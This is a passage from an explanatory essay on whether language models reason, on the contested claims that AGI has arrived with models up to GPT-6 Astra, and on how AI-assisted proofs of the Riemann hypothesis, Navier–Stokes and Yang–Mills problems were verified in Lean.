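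Models normally choose each token partly at random, which can cause errors. Shojaee and colleagues also removed this source of error by making R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 still collapsed, at eight disks, slightly earlier than before.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a kind of slip that this change would not remove. When a model works through a long series of similar tokens, its attention mechanism gives a little weight to the wrong ones. These small errors accumulate, and the model produces a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Accuracy should therefore stay close to 100% for short tasks and fall for longer ones. The researchers found that this account fit their data much better than one in which slips are independent.

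Their version of Hanoi left the model almost nothing to work out. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the model a rule for which disk to move. It had to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 1 is 1 in binary, so the smallest disk moves. Move 2 is 10, so the second smallest moves, and move 3 is 11, so the smallest moves again. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew.

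Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, a formula with two adjustable numbers usually predicted the models' accuracy well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model use one fixed method. A good fit doesn't prove that the errors arise the way the researchers describe. But their experiment shows that a model's accuracy can collapse on a task that requires hardly any reasoning, so Apple's graphs are weaker evidence that the models failed at reasoning.

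Examining individual mistakes might settle the dispute. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test in which a model writes down the disks' positions after every move, so researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

### What newer models can do

The biggest change has been in Blocks World, where the models Apple tested had all collapsed by 30 blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could solve puzzles in which it had to dig out and stack more than 100 target blocks, while conventional planning programs ran into trouble at about 25. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which models such as GPT-5 produced correct plans of up to 1,194 steps, more than the Tower of Hanoi requires with ten disks. However, the newer models had an easier version of the puzzle,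 because they could spread blocks out on the table, while Apple allowed only three stacks.

Gemini failed occasionally at first and more often as the puzzles grew, but its accuracy did not drop abruptly to zero. It solved about 58% of a series of puzzles with up to 220 target blocks. Bohnet and colleagues describe its successful plans as the shortest possible but also report that it found the shortest solution in only 21% of cases, which means many of its plans must have been longer than necessary.

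In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) still found abrupt collapses when they tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including Hanoi. They take a sudden fall as a sign of pattern matching because they think a model that was really reasoning would get worse gradually. Their own formula for Hanoi undermines this argument, because it shows that small slips alone make accuracy fall steeply with each added disk, even if the model uses a sound method throughout.

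All these tests came before GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show where the limit is now. But they make it hard to argue that Apple had found a fixed limit.

### Whether a model that slips is reasoning

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the models should have been able to do. Marcus conceded that many people also fail at Hanoi with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do such things reliably and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's accuracy. That is a reasonable standard for AGI, but it's too high for reasoning, since many people would fail it too.

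Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, objected to the idea that a system either truly reasons or merely memorises. People catch a ball using rules of thumb, without solving equations, and Chan thinks models also rely on learned shortcuts that can be more or less general. The Decoder quotes him asking why anyone should judge a language model without tools when even ordinary chatbots can run code. He thought the models sensibly reasoned less on large puzzles because they recognised that the task was hopeless.

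Shojaee and colleagues answered the point about code in their revision with a comparison that Marcus also used. A teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. A program for Hanoi is easy to find online, so a model that writes one may only be reproducing it. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, but the comparison also works against Apple's, because a teacher would not decide that a student had failed to understand long division because of a slip on the two-hundredth line.

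Correct answers don't settle this kind of dispute either. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the study's mazes and Claude Opus 4.7 about 30%, but argues that even such high accuracy doesn't imply visual planning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspect that the dispute over Apple's paper may ultimately be a philosophical one about what reasoning is.

The two sides are closer on what a better test would look like. Shojaee and colleagues accept that letting a model use code is informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to devise one. Chan wants to know whether models can handle complex, real-world tasks with the tools they normally have. A test that posed an unfamiliar problem and allowed code would address both concerns. It would also be more useful to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, since a person who uses a model to attack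 a computer network will let it write and run programs.

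## Claims that AGI has arrived, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

While Apple's critics and defenders were arguing about whether models can reason, other researchers had already claimed much more. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 could be seen as an early form of AGI, and by September 2026 the head of the chip company Nvidia was announcing that AGI had arrived. Models improved enormously between these two claims, but many of the arguments about them stayed the same.

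### "Sparks" in an unfinished GPT-4

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI was still developing, could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. They found its performance strikingly close to a person's and concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

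"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" based its case on the breadth of GPT-4's abilities. The model could answer a legal question and then write a program, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. The paper also examined GPT-4's limits and suggested that a fuller AGI might require something beyond next-word prediction.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" claimed that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM had more general intelligence than earlier AI, which anyone can test by giving old and new systems the same wide range of tasks. It is much harder to think of a result that would disprove the paper's other claim, that GPT-4 could be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. The day after the paper appeared, Gary Marcus asked whether a calculator, Siri or the early chatbot Eliza would qualify too.

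Marcus was more worried that outsiders couldn't check the evidence. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had worked out an answer or been trained on it. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to its training data, so even a newly written question might soon be included. Readers also had to trust the Microsoft team's choice of problems, because they couldn't repeat the tests on the same unfinished model.

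In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) writes that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. This overstates the agreement, since Marcus also disputed the facts. But settling the facts did not end the argument about AGI, which continued after Scale AI's researchers found in 2024 that GPT-4 did as well on newly written school maths problems as on the old ones. That result is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just reciting the old answers.

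*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), written by 33 researchers including Marcus, scored models on ten human mental abilities worth 10 points each and counted only a full 100 as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27. It earned 8 points for general knowledge but none for visual processing or on-the-spot reasoning, although the Microsoft team had listed vision among the fields it could handle and reasoning among its core abilities. A supporter of the Sparks paper could still argue that a score of 27 fits an early and incomplete AGI.

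### Judging machines as people judge each other

By 2026 some academics no longer called AI's general intelligence "incomplete". *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, argues that current language models already have general intelligence. The paper, by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, starts from a common informal definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

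Chen and colleagues accept that there is no exact line between having general intelligence and lacking it, but they think there are clear cases on either side. People have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. In their account, people judge whether someone else is intelligent by listening to what that person says and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their head. They infer that the person understands because this best explains what the person does. Chen and colleagues think the same inference should work for a machine, and that it would be unfair to demand more.

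Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In an experiment reported in March 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people. The next level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, which the authors say the best models have also reached. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any human could achieve it.

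Much of the essay answers objections by finding a person, or an imaginary being, with the same shortcoming:

- Models make things up, but people have false memories and assert them confidently.
- Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.
- Models don't set their own goals, but the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers correctly whenever asked, would still be intelligent.
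- Models need far more examples than a child does, but someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who took one.

These replies work well against anyone who treats a single shortcoming as decisive, but they are weaker against the view that the shortcomings together show something is missing. Hawking had goals, learned from experience and could remember the previous week, and the people in the other examples each have most of what the models lack.

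Philosophers' first reactions differed widely. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that they had had it for more than two years. The next person replied "No, of course not", and the moderator then asked for arguments. One reader thought the comparison was unfair because a model can draw on far more data, memory and energy than a person, so an equally intelligent model should do better.

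### Whether the inside matters

Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that good answers aren't enough to establish intelligence. A large enough look-up table, he wrote, could in principle handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks people should also use what they know about where the answers came from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a human but weaker evidence in a machine built to produce it.

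The look-up table shows that intelligence can't simply mean giving good answers, but it is less useful for explaining a real machine. If there were only ten sensible choices for each word, a table covering every 100-word conversation would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin acknowledges that the table is impossible in practice but says this doesn't affect a point about concepts. A language model can't be such a table, though, so a critic still has to explain how it gives good answers without intelligence. Maudlin replies that language models themselves prove that a much smaller unintelligent system can do it, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

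Other readers thought the definition of AGI shifted during the argument. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. He wrote that, by their definition, a disembodied alien might be intelligent without having AGI, because it would lack human abilities such as motor control. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem Story raised by leaving physical skills out of their definition.

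Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature*, and Marcus posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, as in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They argue that high scores on chosen tests are not the same as this competence, and that people can game the tests. A much weaker chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly "passed" the Turing test years earlier by exploiting gullible judges.

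They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then do it with photographs they had never seen. The three authors don't think this shows that the pigeons could reason abstractly or flexibly.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two often reached the same verdicts, but a test that compared only verdicts would have missed a difference in how they handled thin or conflicting evidence. People tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer, even when the prompt said that the matter was uncertain.

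The reply argues both that models cope with uncertainty worse than people do and that they reach their answers by the wrong kind of process. Testers can measure the first difference and see whether it shrinks in newer models, but no score could answer the second complaint. Because the reply doesn't separate the two arguments, it is hard to say what result would answer its objections.

Some of their other evidence was already weak. They cite two analyses from 2023 to argue that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity depends on how firms use AI as well as what it can do. And they play down models' solutions to open mathematics problems as searches through known techniques. That view became harder to defend in September, when OpenAI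 disclosed an unreleased model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a vaguer claim than the headlines about his "AGI era" suggested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, he recalled that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would recognise that AGI had arrived. "It hasn't played out like that at all," he said. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what other people would think, and he gave no checkable threshold of his own.

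Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote without hedging on 6 September, three days after the launch, that "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, who had called the city the birthplace of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang could still be right, but this financial interest makes his statement poor evidence, especially as he didn't define AGI.

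It was Huang's second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered him an unusual definition of AGI as AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever (Fortune, 2026). If AGI had already arrived by March, it can't have arrived with Astra. Investors did not seem to care much about the September announcement, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why.

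Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. People can test that prediction, but matching all human abilities is a much higher standard than that of Chen and colleagues, who would accept a system with gaps as long as its abilities were broad enough.

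Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney also rejected the claim, arguing that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, nobody can show whether Astra has reached AGI.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, the Nilsson Employment Test, in which a machine has to do people's jobs, and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The society also lists work on robots and self-driving cars. It states that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a test.

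The comparison shows how little of this older work anyone had applied to Astra. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain. On the newer benchmarks, Astra scored close to the maximum on FrontierMath, but OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

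The society also notes that, by OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model found the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. If a company combines the best results of several models, it can describe a general intelligence that no single one of them has.

### The launch figures that kept changing

OpenAI was also still revising its evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page for Fortune. Besides the changes to a rival's FrontierMath score, she found these:

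| Figure on the page | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | About three hours later | The next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Some of the changes made Astra look better. Its predecessor's hallucination rate was at first given as about three times Astra's, and for a while as nearly five times. The ExploitBench change made Astra's lead look smaller. Astra's score of 39% on the version built from recent flaws was seven times the original comparison figure of 5.5%, but only about three and a half times the revised figure of 11.5%. TNW noted that two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark also went up.

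OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said the 11.5% came from a reasoning setting that customers can't use with Sol. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were routine, and suggested that companies should have to say what they changed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford criticized the practice as "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves.

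Reuel and Hardy also found that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether random variation could explain a drop from 4.2% to 2%. Chance alone could easily shift a rate of 4.2% by almost 2 points in either direction on a test of 500 questions, but would rarely shift it by more than about half a point on a test of 5,000.

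None of the changes would decide whether Astra is AGI, because no serious definition depends on a difference that small. An outside ranking was more awkward for the company, which had just announced Astra as the world's most intelligent model. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to TNW. But Astra was far ahead of Sol on ARC Prize's games. Two independent testers therefore disagreed about whether Astra was much more capable than Sol, a question that doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

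### Four definitions and one model

**Economic value.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. To apply this definition, someone has to decide which work counts and then find out whether AI does it better. A score like Astra's 72.6% on computer use doesn't show this without a comparison to skilled workers. Rebecca Johnson objects that what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions, and that the definition favours productivity over care or ethical judgement. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", but this doesn't specify which humans or which abilities.

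The ARC Prize Foundation counts a system as AGI only if it can learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Astra matched people on the foundation's games only when it could use OpenAI's memory tools.

**Breadth against human abilities.** Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of results on mental tests. The profile is more informative than the total:

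| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

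GPT-5 gained 30 points but still scored zero for storing new memories. A later model that got full marks on everything else but still couldn't store new memories would score 90 and fail.

That standard may be too strict. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. David Duffy, another reader of Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory problems. He doesn't think such deficits prevent someone from being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that their standard is for machines, and that an assistant that can't learn its job over time can't replace a well-educated adult.

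Astra's score also depends on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores memories in its parameters or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying ability and are wary of tasks that a system can solve by "compensatory strategies". A tester who accepts written notes as memory could give Astra many of the points that GPT-5 missed, while one who considers them a workaround could still give it zero for memory.

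Google DeepMind's scheme for classifying AGI rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. It put the leading language models on the first level, "Emerging AGI". According to Aguilera Briones, most older ideas of AGI correspond to a higher level, "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached. The "Emerging AGI" rating is close to the Sparks claim, since an "emerging" AGI is much like an early and incomplete one.

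Applied to Astra, these definitions and the argument in *Nature* give different answers:

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear without evidence from real jobs |
| ARC Prize's definition | Not shown, though it matched people on the games with OpenAI's tools |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not, and the score depends on how testers treat its notes |
| DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" | Yes, since weaker models already did |
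| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Open to dispute |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, since they thought earlier models did |

Even the people who popularized the term "AGI" disagree on how to use it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. They may largely agree about what the models can do but disagree over whether "general" should mean broad, efficient or creative.

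### What agreeing on a definition first would settle

Aguilera Briones proposes settling how to judge a definition of AGI before arguing about whether a system meets it. He scores proposed definitions on five criteria. He also examines who wrote each one, who would profit from it, who certifies that a system has met it and who may change it.

As a trial, he assesses the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds only under a definition based on task performance. It fails under DeepMind's levels, the psychological approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, and definitions based on learning efficiency. Under the economic definition, he can't settle the claim without evidence that AI is replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so other people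 might get different results. Still, the trial shows that the claim's wording makes it easy to confuse beating an adult on "many" tasks with matching an adult's full range.

Agreeing on a definition would end some disputes. Huang could not have announced that AGI had arrived in March based on a hypothetical billion-dollar company and again in September because of a new model. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could stop disagreeing about whether AGI is here and compare how broadly and efficiently today's models learn. The forecasters on Cotra's panel would have found out before voting that they were using different definitions.

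Other disputes would move to an earlier stage, where people who would gain or lose from the answer would argue over which definition to adopt. OpenAI wrote its own, can replace it and would benefit from meeting it. A rival, a regulator and a trade union would each have reasons to prefer another. Maudlin would reject any definition that relied only on behaviour. Even after everyone had agreed on a definition, testers would still have to decide whether Astra's notes are memories, which harness to use and whether the model had seen the questions.

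Marcus's case shows that a shared definition may do little to bind the people who sign it. He accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", and then pointed to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write the 2025 definition and some of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The charge is partly fair. Marcus could reasonably use a second test as further evidence, but a model might meet only one of the two standards, and he would then need to say which result mattered more.

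A general agreement is also unlikely to come quickly. A survey about twenty years ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and the three and a half years between the Sparks paper and Astra did not bring agreement. It would be easier, and would help sooner, if anyone who claims or denies that AGI has arrived stated which definition they are using and what result would change their mind. Walsh and the two parties to the bet have come close to doing this without needing the rest of the field to agree with them.

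Some decisions don't require a definition of AGI. On the day Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. His argument would be just as strong if everyone agreed that Astra was not AGI.

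## Mathematical proofs: correctness agreed in a day, significance still disputed

Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require a definition of AGI, and experts have agreed much faster on whether AI's proofs were correct than they have about its test scores. They went on arguing about whether a proof answered the right question and how much of it was the AI's own work.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, then withdrew the claim because the model had only found existing solutions. Checking those solutions would not have exposed the mistake, since checking whether a proof is correct does not show whether it is new. By May 2026 OpenAI had a new result on another Erdős problem, the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called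 it the first AI proof that the field's top journal would probably have published if people had done it alone.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, an infinite sum (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …) that mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The function encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, it equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the expected number. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong.

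On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. There was no paper, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A referee reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need almost a year and a half to finish.

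The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that it was correct.

Long proofs written for people can take far longer to settle. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check was finished only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

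### Four questions published beforehand

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through them in turn:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by it? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording.
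2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes every file without an error? Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? An author could change a key definition so that a hard theorem becomes trivially true. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that.
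4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks each logical step, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's servers and finished on the same day as the official certification. He also confirmed that the code proves a broader version of the hypothesis (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks a day later.

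### Why one checker was not enough

A bug that came to light in September shows why people wanted more than Lean's own check. The security company Trail of Bits used the bug to make Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it published as *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

Lean can evaluate an expression by applying its logical definitions or by running compiled code. Trail of Bits requested one byte of some text, starting at a position far beyond its end. The definitions gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the entire text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string was equal to a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

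The trick was easy to detect because it did not involve the kernel. Lean can list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a theorem depends on, and the fake proof needed an extra axiom that amounted to trusting the compiler. Rubinstein found that the theorems in Alpöge's proof depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof cannot have used this trick.

A flaw in the kernel might not show up in that list. Independent checkers help because a false proof would have to pass all of them, which is unlikely when different people wrote them in different languages. One of them, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems rely on and found no errors. The checkers could still share a mistake in Lean's underlying logic. Two of them therefore come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The volunteers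 also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

That leaves the first of Buzzard's questions, which no program can answer. Someone has to read the formal statement and judge whether it correctly expresses the intended claim. People had done this in advance for the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's two best-known proofs show how much trouble the statement can cause.

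### Navier–Stokes and the permitted force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In the form OpenAI used, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, Δu represents internal friction and f is an external force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations sometimes fail to describe them.

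OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased model had found a blow-up in the Navier-Stokes equations, with a proof formalised in Lean. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* that the fluid starts at rest and its velocity becomes unbounded, although its total kinetic energy stays finite. The construction begins with a flow that speeds up without limit but doesn't quite satisfy the equations, because it leaves behind a stress that also becomes infinite. Small, rapid oscillations cancel this stress on average, and the remainder is smooth enough to count as an external force.

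The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. Its official statement of the problem, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, includes an option C that allows an external force. OpenAI's proof therefore meets the wording, although the company does not intend to claim the prize. But Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts think of the problem as the one without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that OpenAI had settled Clay's version, but that "the most important problem is unsolved."

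Diego Córdoba, who developed the general approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended the use of a force by pointing out that every known fluid is under some external force. That is a good reason to study forces in general, but a weaker defence of this one, which had to be contrived so precisely that nothing like it could occur in nature. On 17 September, nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force. OpenAI's method therefore cannot be extended to the problem most experts care about.

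A result can meet a criterion fixed in advance and still seem beside the point to the field. Fefferman's wording excluded one easier variant by requiring a space without walls, whereas an important earlier result on a related set of equations had relied on a cylinder, as Quanta Magazine explained. But it allowed an external force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing the forced approach for several years, so specialists could see that someone might win the prize this way, and the wording still allowed it when OpenAI did.

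A result without forcing may soon follow the forced one. According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao on 20 November discussed another AI-assisted proof, readable but incomplete, of a Navier–Stokes blow-up without any force.

### A correct theorem with a different written proof

OpenAI also published a paper for people to read, and its Lean code does not simply repeat the paper's argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with an example of how this can happen. Someone wants to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrongly factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the original expression equals 1, but the factorised one equals −1. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the theorem, but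 the user's written argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the paper and the code give different bounds on the fluid's pressure and reach them by different reasoning. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that mathematicians still need to referee the paper before relying on its intermediate steps.

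This matters more to someone who wants to build on the method than to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up. People had begun working through the method within about two months. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) completed a readable account of OpenAI's argument in November, claiming no original mathematics for it, and then simplified the proof.

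### The Yang–Mills committee

With Yang–Mills theory, experts had to work out what the formal statement should be after the proof had arrived. Physicists use this theory to describe forces between subatomic particles, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its models had proved this, which was the first half of another Clay prize problem. The second half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open.

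OpenAI at first showed the proof to only five physicists, Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*. The five included the Nobel laureate David Gross and Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They released the code a week later, after weeks of frustration among mathematicians, as Lausson (2026) described it in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

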